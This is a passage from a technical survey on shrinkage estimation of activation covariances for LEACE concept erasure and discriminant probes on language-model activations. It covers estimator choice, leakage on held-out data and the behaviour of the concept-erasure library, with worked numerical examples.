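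The method can't distinguish between the 3,597 unseen directions, so it gives them all the same variance, and it can't correct the eigenvectors. *Cleaning correlation matrices with external information* (2026) describes work by Goldberg and colleagues on portfolios, where bias in the leading eigenvector did more damage than errors in the eigenvalues. They correct this bias by pulling the eigenvector towards a known direction, which in their case gives every stock equal weight. For activations, a large unlabelled corpus could supply that direction, as it could for the similar method of Seong and colleagues. Fitting a few shared factors to the data doesn't avoid the difficulty either. In *Directional Variance Adjustment*, Bartz, Hatrick and colleagues (2011) found that factor models have a systematic error much like that of the sample eigenvalues.

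If the background variances are uneven, Leeb and Romanov recommend whitening with the background covariance, shrinking the eigenvalues, and then undoing the whitening. For a broad class of strong directions, this also brings the estimated eigenvectors closer to the true ones. The method requires an accurate background covariance, which a few hundred labelled texts can't provide but a corpus might.

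Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, take a very different approach to dominant directions in language models. Their principal component smoothing (PCS) is

(1 − β)S + βλ_max I,

with β = 0.9, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. It resembles linear shrinkage, except that the target is the largest variance instead of the average. They state a theorem that PCS is statistically more stable than Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage when a few eigenvalues dominate.

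The PCS estimate has a stable condition number. Every eigenvalue after smoothing lies between 0.9λ_max and λ_max, so the condition number never exceeds 1.11, whatever the data. But a fixed multiple of the identity would be even more stable, so stability doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. In the central example, PCS gives the unseen directions a variance of about 9,000 when the true value is 1. Its squared error is about 81 million, compared with 146 for S on the same scale. Since λ_max has a standard error of 6 percent, the variance PCS gives each background direction also changes by about 570 from one sample to the next.

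For a probe, using PCS is nearly the same as using no covariance, because multiplying δ by a matrix with condition number 1.11 turns it by at most about 3 degrees.

Zang and colleagues designed PCS to compare models, not to build probes. Their compression score is minus half the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. After smoothing, each logarithm is within 0.11 of log λ_max, so the score depends almost entirely on λ_max and the number of dimensions. The score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with capability across 18 models. It may therefore be useful, but the correlation isn't evidence that PCS estimates a covariance accurately.

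### Heavy tails and robust estimators

The central example assumed Gaussian data, but massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Suppose a researcher draws 500 tokens at random from many texts, and three of them have a value of about 1,400 in one coordinate. The sample variance of that coordinate is then about 12,000. OAS and the other Gaussian formulas give an intensity of 0.006 or less, as before. Ledoit and Wolf's own formula, which accounts for variation in the vectors' lengths, gives about 0.33.

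If k tokens contain a dominant spike of size A, Ledoit and Wolf's formula gives a shrinkage intensity of about 1/k, and the unseen directions get a variance of about A²/(nd). With the background's contribution included, that variance is about 1.3 here, which is close to the true value only by luck. With A = 8,000 it would be about 30.

Robust covariance estimators limit the influence of extreme vectors. The simplest one divides every vector by its length after centring, so that each token counts equally. In the sample with three spikes, this reduces the dominant variance from 12,000 times the background to about 25 times. The best shrinkage intensity for a Gaussian direction of that size is 0.98, so shrinkage works again. Extreme vectors can also distort the mean used for centring, and the median of each coordinate is a simple substitute.

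Equal lengths solve only the problem of rare extremes. If the variance of 10,000 comes from ordinary variation at every token, dividing by the lengths leaves it at about 3,900 times the background, and the best γ is still only 0.01. Dividing by the lengths also changes the relative sizes of the variances. Tyler's estimator corrects for this by solving

Σ̂ = (d/n) Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ / (xₖᵀΣ̂⁻¹xₖ),

which measures each vector's length relative to Σ̂ itself. It needs more samples than dimensions, so with few texts a researcher has to add shrinkage at every step of the iteration and choose its intensity as well. Both methods estimate Σ only up to an overall scale, and both discard any information about the concept in the length of the vectors.

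### Tokens from the same text

A text about cooking shifts all its activation vectors in similar directions, so 200 tokens from it carry less information than 200 tokens from different texts. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For the mean of m tokens per text with within-text correlation ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 texts of 200 tokens each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 20,000 tokens give an estimate of the mean about as precise as 960 independent tokens would.

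This is only a rough guide for a covariance, which averages products of deviations. If the activations are Gaussian and every direction has a within-text correlation of 0.1, those products have a correlation of 0.1² = 0.01. The design effect is then about 3, and the sample is equivalent to about 6,700 independent tokens. That token count is lower if high-variance directions are more strongly correlated within a text, or if some texts vary more than others.

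A formula that uses n = 20,000 shrinks too little in either case. For the earlier covariance, in which half of the 4,096 variances are 0.5 and half are 1.5, the best γ is 0.45 for 20,000 independent tokens and 0.71 for 6,700. The formula would give only about 0.24 for the correlated sample, because its numerator, the estimated error of S, is too small by a factor of 3. Its denominator, the distance from S to the target, correctly includes the extra error, so it is larger than it would be with independent tokens.

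Bartz and Müller found the same pattern in simulated time series. As the correlation between successive samples increased, the best intensity rose and the standard estimate fell. They correct the estimate's numerator by adding the covariances between products at different time lags. Sancetta's earlier correction did the same, but it underestimated the error of S in finite samples and became worse as it included more lags. Bartz and Müller then classified imagined movements from the brain recordings of 80 people, using 10 training trials for each. Their method beat standard shrinkage for 78 percent of the people or slightly more, and did about as well as cross-validation, which took far longer. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (Burda and Jarosz, 2021) extends nonlinear shrinkage to correlated samples.

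Texts allow a simpler correction, because different texts are usually independent. Let Mₖ be the average of xxᵀ over the tokens of text k, after subtracting the overall mean. With K texts of equal length, S is the average of the Mₖ, and

V ≈ Σₖ ‖Mₖ − S‖² / [K(K − 1)d].

This counts texts instead of tokens, so it is valid for any pattern of correlation within a text. It is noisy when there are only a few texts, and a single unusual text can dominate it.

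Sampling one token per text makes the standard formulas valid again, but it reduces 20,000 tokens to 100. In the example, the error after the best shrinkage would be 0.249, versus 0.178 when S uses every token and γ is correct. The target alone has an error of 0.25, so using the 100 tokens barely reduces the error. Using every token is therefore better if the tool will be applied at every token. If a probe reads only the last token, the researcher has to work with one vector per text, because the other tokens may have a different covariance.

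Vectors may not be independent even when each comes from a different text. Sadeghi and Becker read one token per text, but their truthfulness data pair each question with several true and false answers, so several texts share a question. When they compute confidence intervals, they resample each question together with all its answers. The formula for V can use the same grouping, with questions in place of texts.

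## Shrinkage inside linear concept erasure

LEACE makes the smallest edit, in mean square, that achieves linear guardedness, and it needs the covariance of all the activations to find that edit. When labelled texts are few, a researcher has to shrink this covariance or estimate it from other data. That choice affects how much else the edit changes, but not how completely LEACE erases the concept from the texts used to fit it.

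### Why equal class means are enough

A linear predictor computes b + wᵀx for an activation vector x. If the loss is convex, like the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a class with mean μ is at least the loss at the average prediction, b + wᵀμ. When the two class means are equal, the best constant predictor therefore does at least as well as any other linear predictor. When the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference δ lowers the cross-entropy below that of the best constant.

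This is why linear guardedness requires a cross-covariance of zero. *LEACE* proves the result for any number of classes.

The guarantee covers only convex losses, so it does not extend to accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from this coordinate. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95 percent of balanced examples correctly. Equal means rule out such a threshold only if the two class distributions have similar shapes.

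### Deriving the smallest edit

Write the edit as x − Q(x − μ), where μ is the overall mean. It changes the class difference from δ to δ − Qδ, so erasure requires Qδ = δ. If q is row i of Q, coordinate i changes by qᵀ(x − μ), which has mean square qᵀΣq, with Σ the covariance of all the activations. Minimising this subject to qᵀδ = δᵢ makes q proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, and stacking the rows gives

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

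The edit changes every coordinate as little as possible, whatever the basis, so it is also the smallest edit when some directions are weighted more heavily than others.

For concepts with several classes, *LEACE* describes three steps: whitening the activations with W = Σ^(−1/2), projecting them orthogonally onto the subspace perpendicular to every column of W times the cross-covariance matrix, and undoing the whitening with W⁻¹. A binary concept has only one such column, proportional to Wδ, and multiplying out the three steps gives the formula above. Any other whitening matrix gives the same eraser, because it differs from W only by a rotation, which cancels when the whitening is undone.

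The edit moves each vector along δ until its score, δᵀΣ⁻¹x, equals the mean's score. The score's weights, Σ⁻¹δ, point in the same direction as an LDA probe's weights, because using the total covariance instead of the within-class covariance only rescales them. LEACE therefore measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ but moves the vector along δ.

### Any positive-definite covariance erases the fitting data

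Replace Σ in the formula with any positive-definite matrix A. The class difference on the fitting texts becomes

δ − δ · (δᵀA⁻¹δ)/(δᵀA⁻¹δ) = 0.

The matrix A cancels, so it could be a shrunk covariance with any γ above 0, the diagonal of S, or the covariance of an unlabelled corpus. The only requirement is that δ is the mean difference of the fitting texts themselves. With several classes, the same argument applies to each column of the cross-covariance. The scale of A cancels too, so shrinkage and the equivalent ridge give the same eraser.

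Truncation does not guarantee this. If the inverse is zero in some directions, the edit leaves the part of δ in those directions unchanged, so the classes still differ there.

At γ = 1, A is a multiple of the identity and the edit becomes

x − δ · δᵀ(x − μ)/(δᵀδ),

an orthogonal projection that removes the component along δ. Apart from a constant shift, this is mean projection, an earlier method. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) does the same for several classes by removing the leading singular directions of the cross-covariance. If SAL removes all of those with nonzero singular values, it is LEACE with full shrinkage, again apart from the shift. The full-rank version is what the rest of this section means by SAL.

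A two-dimensional example shows a drawback of shrinkage. Let Σ have rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), let δ = (1, 0), and let the mean be zero. The second coordinate, x₂, has the same mean in both classes, and the edit changes only the first. The average variance is 1, so shrinkage reduces the covariance from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − γ) and leaves the variances unchanged.

| γ | First coordinate after the edit | Mean squared change |
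|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8x₂ | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.72x₂ | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.4x₂ | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without shrinkage, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which preserves what the two coordinates share. With full shrinkage, it sets the first coordinate to zero. The mean squared change is 0.36 + 0.64γ², so a little shrinkage barely increases it in this example.

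With an estimated covariance, shrinkage can also reduce the damage. If δ is known exactly, the mean squared change for any A is

‖δ‖² · [π(1 − π) + 1/J],

where J is the squared separation that an LDA probe built from A achieves on new texts. The first term is the unavoidable cost of bringing the classes together. The second is unnecessary movement within each class, and a better probe makes it smaller.

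The earlier example with 8,192 samples and 4,096 variances of 0.5 or 1.5 therefore also applies to erasers. When the class means differ equally in both halves, the movement within classes is 2.0 times the minimum with S alone, 1.33 times with an orthogonal projection, and 1.21 times with the γ of 0.67 that minimises covariance error. When δ is noisy, the best γ for an eraser can differ from the best γ for a probe, because the eraser's damage depends on the estimated δ, while the probe's accuracy depends on the true δ.

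Full shrinkage is most harmful when one direction has far more variance than the others. Suppose δ has length 1, with 1 percent of its squared length in a direction of variance 10,000 and the rest in directions of variance 1. The orthogonal projection has a mean squared change of 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99, or about 101, compared with 1.01 for erasure with the true covariance. The change is larger because the projection moves vectors along δ mainly in response to variation that has almost nothing to do with the concept.

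### Fewer texts than dimensions

When n is less than d, the formula in *LEACE* uses a pseudo-inverse. The result looks perfect on the fitting texts. To see why, put the centred activations in the rows of an n by d matrix X, and the centred labels in a column z. An entry of z is 1 − π for a text with the concept and −π for a text without it. Then

S = XᵀX/n and π(1 − π)δ = Xᵀz/n.

Multiplying π(1 − π)δ by the pseudo-inverse of S gives β = X⁺z, the smallest weights that minimise the squared error of predicting z from X.

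The rows of X always sum to zero. If this is their only linear dependence, as it almost always is when n is at most d, some weights β reproduce the labels z exactly, so Xβ = z. Then δᵀβ = zᵀXβ/(nπ(1 − π)) = zᵀz/(nπ(1 − π)) = 1. LEACE subtracts δ · βᵀ(x − μ)/(βᵀδ), which for a text used for fitting equals δ times that text's entry in z.

Each fitting text with the concept therefore moves by −(1 − π)δ, and each one without it moves by πδ. With balanced classes, every fitting text moves by half of δ, in a direction that depends on its class. The eraser has fitted the labels perfectly, and the variation within each class does not change on these texts.

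The edit has a smaller effect on new texts. Suppose that 500 texts have Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions with within-class covariance I, and that the true class means are 4 units apart, so the best linear classifier reaches 97.7 percent accuracy. The estimated δ then has a squared length of about 48.8, of which 16 is signal and 32.8 is noise. The edit moves the two classes relative to each other by the full estimated δ on the fitting texts, but by only about a third of it on new texts.

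A very small γ gives nearly the same eraser as the pseudo-inverse, whereas the two gave very different directions for the earlier LDA probe with a within-class covariance. The total covariance includes the spread between the class means, so δ always lies in the span of S and has no component in the unseen directions for a very small γ to magnify.

### What remains on new texts

Let e be the error in the estimated mean difference, so that the true difference is δ − e, and let w = A⁻¹δ. Applying the edit to the true difference leaves

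−e + δ · (wᵀe)/(wᵀδ).

Error in the covariance estimate cannot cause leakage by itself, because no difference remains when e is zero, however bad the estimate is. When e is not zero, a difference generally remains even if A is the true covariance. Error in the estimate then only changes how much of δ the second term adds to the existing error.

Even that second term makes no difference to a classifier trained afresh on the erased activations. If two erasers, A and B, have the same δ but different covariances, B moves each vector only along δ, and A sends every point on a line parallel to δ to the same place. Applying B and then A therefore gives the same result as applying A alone. Each eraser's output can be computed from the other's in this way, so a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights will do equally well on either.

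In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate after erasure is always a multiple of the second. If the true difference is (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 0), a retrained classifier can use the difference of 0.2 in the second coordinate, which does not depend on γ.

For balanced Gaussian classes, we can calculate how much the best retrained classifier recovers. After whitening, each coordinate of e has variance 4/n, so the squared length of e is about 4d/n. If M is the original separation, the separation M′ after erasure satisfies

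1/M′² ≈ 1/M² + n/(4d).

This holds for any within-class covariance, because whitening removes it from the problem. The table uses d = 4,096 and M = 4, so the accuracy before erasure is 97.7 percent. The last column is for the flat case, where every within-class variance is 1. It shows how much the eraser moves new texts within their classes without shrinkage, compared with γ = 1.

| Fitting texts | Best accuracy after erasure | Movement within classes, γ = 0 relative to γ = 1 |
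|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 1.1 |
| 3,700 | 82% | 10 |
| 8,192 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 40,960 | 62% | 1.1 |
| 409,600 | 54% | 1.0 |
| 4,194,304 | 51% | 1.0 |

An eraser fitted on 500 texts hides almost nothing from a classifier with unlimited new data. A probe trained on a few hundred texts would recover less than the table shows, because it is also short of data. Lowering the best accuracy to 55 percent takes about 260,000 texts for fitting the eraser.

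Shrinkage prevents the extra damage near n = d (last column) but cannot change the leakage (middle column), which only a better estimate of δ reduces.

The parts of a model after the edit are not retrained, so γ has its full effect on them. They receive the exact vector that the eraser produces, including any needless movement along δ.

### When the concept has as many dimensions as the activations

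LEACE removes one dimension for a binary concept and at most k − 1 for a concept with k classes. It also accepts numerical labels, such as a second embedding of the same text, which can have as many dimensions as the activations. If the cross-covariance has rank d, the dimension of the activations, LEACE removes every direction and replaces each activation vector with the mean. No choice of γ prevents this, because changing the covariance doesn't change which directions must be removed.

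Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) meet this problem in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, where they ask what a medical model uses beyond the features that clinicians select. They treat an embedding of the clinicians' features as the concept and an embedding of the raw data as the activations. In their small example, each embedding has four coordinates, and the correlations between matching coordinates are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact LEACE deletes all four coordinates, including the two that the clinicians' features capture only weakly.

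With few samples, the label needs fewer dimensions to do this. If n is at most d and the labels have n − 1 independent dimensions, the estimated cross-covariance spans all the centred fitting texts, so erasure maps each of them to the mean. For example, forty texts with a 39-dimensional numerical label are enough.

Large sets of classes cause the same difficulty. Naowarat and colleagues erased speaker identity from HuBERT, a speech model with 768-dimensional activations, using recordings of 1,172 speakers. After they removed 100 dimensions, a probe still identified the speaker of 23.8 percent of speech segments from a different group of speakers, and the error rate for recognising speech sounds rose from 12.2 to 12.6 percent. After they removed 500, the probe identified 6.9 percent and the error rate was 17.1 percent. Removing all 768 reduced speaker identification to 2.7 percent, the same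 as a constant guess, but raised the error rate for speech sounds to 92 percent.

### Erasing with the labels in hand

If the label of every text is known when the edit is applied, the activation covariance is unnecessary. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, derives this version under the name Oracle LEACE. It predicts the activations from the labels by least squares, subtracts the prediction and restores the mean. The only matrix it inverts is the covariance of the labels, which for a binary concept is a single number. The edit is then

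x + (π − z)δ,

where z is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if not. This is exactly the movement that the pseudo-inverse version of LEACE makes on its fitting texts when n is less than d.

Oracle LEACE changes the activations less than LEACE because it doesn't move activations relative to others in the same class. In the two-dimensional example with balanced classes, its mean squared change is 0.25, compared with 0.36 for LEACE. Oracle LEACE also doesn't require choosing a shrinkage intensity.

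Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the label, so it can add information about the concept in nonlinear form. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI recommends Oracle LEACE mainly for frozen models, which cannot learn to use the added information. Ordinary LEACE doesn't use the label of the text it edits, so its edit cannot add information about that label.

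Noise in δ causes a separate problem. If a researcher estimates δ from one set of texts and applies Oracle LEACE to another, the remaining class difference is −e, where e is the full error in the estimate. In the flat example with 500 texts, e is about 5.7 units long, while the original class means were 4 units apart, so erasure would raise the best linear classifier's accuracy from 97.7 to 99.8 percent. Computing δ from the same texts that will be edited avoids this problem and is possible because their labels are known. The linear erasure on those texts is then exact.

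### The 2023 experiments had plenty of data

The first tests of LEACE compared it with other erasers and used far more data than a researcher with a few hundred labels would have. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies. A classifier trained on the erased embeddings to predict each person's profession reached 77.3 percent accuracy, down from 79.3 percent. The typical gap between the shares of men and women whose profession it identified fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap widened to 0.158.

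Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance after the edit, but this is little evidence of how well the erasure works on new data. Naowarat and colleagues point out that such evaluations often fit the eraser and train the probe on the same examples, and LEACE cannot leak the concept on those examples. By the cancellation above, LEACE would have passed this test with any covariance matrix.

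A second experiment erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. LEACE reduced the rank of the embeddings by 17, one less than the number of tags. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds but did not fully erase the tags.

The largest experiment used concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer of a model. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so Belrose and colleagues fitted the first layer's eraser, applied it, ran the next layer on the edited activations, and fitted the next eraser to its output. They scrubbed part of speech from seven LLaMA and Pythia models, using 2²² tokens to fit the erasers and another 2²² to measure how well the models still predicted text. The table gives the loss for three of the models in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss when predictions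 use only token frequencies.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect, so the models do depend on the directions that carry part of speech. SAL did more harm than LEACE in all seven models, which *LEACE* attributes to greater damage to other features. Since SAL is LEACE with full shrinkage (γ = 1), this is evidence that full shrinkage is too much when data are plentiful. However, SAL also omits the constant shift that keeps the mean in place, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of shrinkage.

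After SAL, every model predicted tokens worse than a baseline using only token frequencies, and so did three of the four Pythia models after LEACE. In these cases, the loss is a poor measure of how much the model relies on part of speech, because the edit had broken the model.

None of this tests small samples. With c near 0.001, the shrinkage formulas give a γ close to zero unless the true variances are almost equal. With few texts, the first eraser in scrubbing would also move each text it was fitted on by nearly its exact share of δ but move new texts quite differently. The second layer's eraser would then be fitted to activations unlike those of new texts, and the mismatch could grow with depth.

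### Held-out comparisons

No published work appears to compare LEACE with and without shrinkage on held-out data. The nearest evidence comes from Naowarat and colleagues, who tested each eraser on held-out examples. Their COV method, which uses only the cross-covariance, is LEACE at γ = 1, as is SAL. The table shows the percentage accuracy with which a linear probe recovered each concept after erasure.

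| Activations and concept | No erasure | COV | LEACE | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 99.1 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
| BERT, profession | 74.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BERT fine-tuned on profession, gender | 96.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
| BERT fine-tuned on profession, profession | 84.1 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| HuBERT, speech sounds | 87.8 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 7.8 |
| HuBERT, speakers | 79.9 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 2.7 |

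The two methods leak almost the same amount, as expected from the argument about retrained classifiers. They remove the same directions, so a new probe can recover the same information after either one. The small differences in the fine-tuned model could come from how the probes were trained. Intermediate values of γ should also give the same leakage, so a test that measured only leakage would probably show no effect from shrinkage.

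Naowarat and colleagues also trained probes on only the removed part of the activations, where the covariance matters. Accuracy for speakers was 48.9 percent with LEACE, 18.0 percent with COV, and 48.8 percent with LDA's own directions. For professions, it was 76.0, 72.0, and 76.0 percent, respectively. LEACE matches LDA because it produces the same scores, and its leakage matches COV's because both methods erase the same directions.

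The speaker results are also affected by samples that are not independent. The eraser was fitted on five hours of speech from only 40 people, and the probe had to tell 40 other people apart. Fitting the eraser on the probe's own training data reduced leakage to 2.7 percent, the same as a constant guess. Fitting it on 1,172 other speakers, while still removing 40 dimensions, reduced leakage only to 39.7 percent.

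These experiments did not measure how far each eraser moved the activations or how the edit affected a model's later layers. A useful test of shrinkage would keep a small set of labelled texts fixed, vary γ, and measure both effects on new texts.

### What the software does

EleutherAI distributes LEACE in the Python library concept-erasure. The clearest record of the library's shrinkage method is a June 2023 discussion in the repository of elk, another EleutherAI project. norabelrose (2023), the account of LEACE's first author, had posted code for a shrinkage estimator whose denominator contained the sum of tr S² and (tr S)²/d. A reader asked whether the sum should be a difference, and the answer was yes. According to a later comment, concept-erasure had just switched to a different formula, that of Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya.

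The sign matters most when the true variances are nearly equal. Apart from the sign, the denominator matches that of the Rao–Blackwellised Ledoit–Wolf formula. With that formula's numerator, 40,960 samples and 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, the correct minus sign gives γ = 1, while the plus sign gives about 0.05. When one direction accounts for most of the variance, tr S² is far larger than (tr S)²/d, so the sign hardly matters.

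This record shows which formula the library adopted in 2023, but not whether the current release applies it by default. The library's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, explains how to fit an eraser in batches but does not mention shrinkage. Anyone who needs a particular γ would need to check the installed version's code.

The README's example also cannot show whether a version shrinks the covariance. It fits an eraser to 2,048 samples in 128 dimensions, then checks that logistic regression on the same samples has coefficients below 0.0001. An eraser built with any positive-definite covariance would pass this check. A user could find out by comparing the version's edits with those of the unshrunk formula on a small sample.

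### Regularised variants from 2026

Tello Ayala and colleagues build a selective eraser that sets its shrinkage with OAS. They convert the OAS intensity to a ridge, whiten both embeddings with it, and compute the correlations between matching directions. They then remove only the directions whose correlation reaches a threshold. In their four-coordinate example, this keeps the weakly shared coordinates that exact LEACE deletes.

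Because of the threshold, shrinkage affects what gets erased, which it never does in LEACE. A ridge adds to the variances but not to the covariance between the two embeddings, so it lowers every correlation. For example, if two matching directions have average variance and the ridge equals that variance, a correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.35 and falls below a threshold of 0.4. OAS gives larger ridges for small training batches than for the full dataset, so Tello Ayala and colleagues recompute the operator on all the training data after training and advise choosing the threshold to suit the resulting correlations.

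The paper tested its method on synthetic images with 64-dimensional embeddings. A regularised version of LEACE removed every linear trace of a strongly shared factor, with an R² of 0.000. The paper's method left an R² of 0.051 for that factor and retained the two weakly shared factors, with R² values of 0.71 and 0.64. A quadratic probe still recovered the strongly shared factor with an R² of 0.82 after this edit, so the removal was only linear.

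Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations*, estimate δ differently when removing traces of the recording method from embeddings of brain activity. In one experiment, the recording method was correlated with the task label in the fitting data but not in the test data. They scored predictions by AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect ranking. On 81 new participants, LEACE lowered the score for identifying the recording method only from 0.683 to 0.660, while the score of an existing task classifier fell from 0.753 to 0.656.

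This is probably because the estimated δ mixed the effect of the recording method with the much larger effect of the task. Shrinkage can't fix that because it doesn't change δ. Aimoldin and colleagues instead estimate δ from paired versions of the same trial that differ only in the recording method. They combine it with a regularised covariance in an edit of the same form as LEACE's, restricted to directions in which the pairs differ. The score for the recording method fell to 0.510, and the task score stayed at 0.753.

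For text, the equivalent would be pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept. Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two share, which reduces both confounding and noise in δ.

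## Discriminant probes trained on few labels

A discriminant probe classifies texts with the same score that LEACE removes, δ multiplied by an inverse covariance. An eraser can use any positive-definite covariance and still erase the concept from the texts it was fitted on, but a probe has no such guarantee. A bad covariance estimate directly lowers the probe's accuracy on new texts.

### The LDA rule

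Linear discriminant analysis assumes that the activations in each class are Gaussian, with a separate mean μₖ for each class and the same within-class covariance Σ for all of them. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) gives the score of class k as

xᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ − ½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ,

where πₖ is the share of texts in that class. The probe chooses the class with the highest score. For two equally common classes, it reports the concept when δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) is positive, where m is the midpoint between the class means. The covariance therefore enters through the weights, Σ⁻¹δ. If the assumptions hold and Σ and the means are known, the accuracy is Φ(M/2). Here M = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) is the separation between the classes in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

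The covariance lets a probe use coordinates that don't separate the classes on their own. Suppose Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and δ = (1, 0). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but it predicts much of the noise in the first. LDA's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), so the probe subtracts that noise and reaches 80 percent accuracy, compared with 69 percent from the first coordinate alone. If the correlation estimated from a small sample had the wrong sign, the weights would be proportional to (1, 0.8) and the accuracy would fall to 62 percent.

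When the classes are equally common, replacing Σ with a multiple of the identity turns LDA into the nearest-centroid rule, which assigns each text to the class with the closest mean. Shrinkage does this at γ = 1, and lowering γ moves the probe's direction from δ towards Σ⁻¹δ.

Logistic regression fits its weights to the labels without assuming a distribution for the activations. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* explains that LDA's class weights all share one inverse covariance, which helps when the Gaussian model is right, and that logistic regression is more flexible when that model is wrong. With a very strong penalty on large weights, logistic regression's weight vector also points along δ. On separable data, weakening the penalty moves the vector towards the widest-margin direction. That direction depends only on the texts closest to the boundary, whereas LDA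 uses every text.

### LDA with a pseudo-inverse can fall to chance

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, studied LDA when the number of dimensions d far exceeds the number of samples n. They assumed two Gaussian classes at least a fixed distance apart, with every eigenvalue of Σ between two positive constants. Because the sample covariance has no inverse in this setting, they used a pseudo-inverse. They proved that the worst-case error rate tends to one half as d/n grows without bound.

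Their proof uses the case Σ = I. The eigenvectors of S then point in random directions, independent of the estimated δ, so the n directions that the pseudo-inverse keeps contain on average only a fraction n/d of the squared length of δ. The probe's separation on new texts can't exceed the length of the part of δ in those directions, whatever the sample eigenvalues are. As n/d goes to zero, so does the separation. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) strengthens the result by showing that the error fails to converge to the best possible one even if n/d doesn't go to zero, as long as it stays below some constant less than 1.

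The table shows this for the flat example used for erasure, with d = 4,096, equal variances and true class means 4 standard deviations apart. The best possible accuracy is 97.7 percent. The figures are large-sample approximations and include the noise in δ.

| Training texts | LDA with pseudo-inverse | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 67% |
| 500 | 65% | 87% |
| 2,048 | 79% | 95% |
| 3,700 | 70% | 96% |
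| 4,096 | 50% | 96% |
| 8,192 | 91% | 97% |
| 40,960 | 97% | 98% |

LDA falls to chance when there are very few texts, and also when the number of texts n equals the activation dimension d, where the pseudo-inverse amplifies noise the most. At n = 500, adding a tiny ridge to the covariance would give 86 percent accuracy.

Nearest centroid has an advantage when variances are equal, and a worst-case theorem doesn't predict performance on a particular set of activations. If the class means differ along a few strong directions, we can estimate those directions from even a small sample, and the pseudo-inverse keeps them.

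Bickel and Levina also studied the independence rule, or naive Bayes, which keeps only the diagonal of S and so is LDA with full shrinkage towards the diagonal target. Its error stays bounded as long as log d is small compared with n, but the bound depends on K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix. If K = 1, the rule matches the ideal classifier in the limit. They estimated K at about 30 for a set of leukaemia gene measurements. At that value, the independence rule could have an error rate of up to 28 percent on a problem where the ideal classifier has an error rate of 5 percent.

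The bound can be much weaker for activations. If every pair of the 4,096 coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, one direction would have 410 times the variance of a standardised coordinate, K would be about 456, and the bound in the same problem would rise to 44 percent. The result also assumes that nearly all of each class mean lies in a limited number of coordinates, which makes the means easy to estimate. Without that assumption, noise in δ adds up over thousands of coordinates, as it does for nearest centroid in the first row of the table.

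Some rules fall between assuming full independence and estimating a full covariance. Bickel and Levina keep covariances only between coordinates that are close together in a sequence, which suits time series and image textures but not activations, whose coordinates have no natural order. Ressel and Gardi tried a cruder rule in their salary experiment. They split the 300 coordinates into equal blocks and ran LDA on each block separately, which kept each covariance matrix small. With 30 blocks of 10 coordinates and shrinkage, accuracy on the public leaderboard was 77.0 percent, against 75 percent for ordinary LDA with shrinkage. Cross-validation on the training data had favoured 12 blocks, so part of this gain may come from picking the number of blocks that did best on the leaderboard.

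### Separation that isn't there

A probe built from few texts can seem to separate two classes that don't differ. Suppose d = 100, each class has 100 Gaussian examples, and the true δ is zero. Each class mean has a sampling variance of 1/100 per whitened coordinate, so the estimated difference has an expected squared length of 100 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 2. S has 198 degrees of freedom because two class means are estimated, so inverting it inflates this expected value by a factor of 198/(198 − 100 − 1), or 2.04. The expected estimate of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is therefore about 4.1, although the true value is 0.

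A squared separation of 4.1 between Gaussian classes corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(√4.1/√2), or about 0.92. The training scores are separated to this degree because the distance between their class means, divided by their pooled standard deviation, equals the estimated separation. On new texts, however, the AUROC is 0.5. Chance variation between samples explains little of the estimate of 4.1, since its standard deviation is only about 0.8.

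| Examples per class, d = 100 | Expected squared separation | Apparent AUROC |
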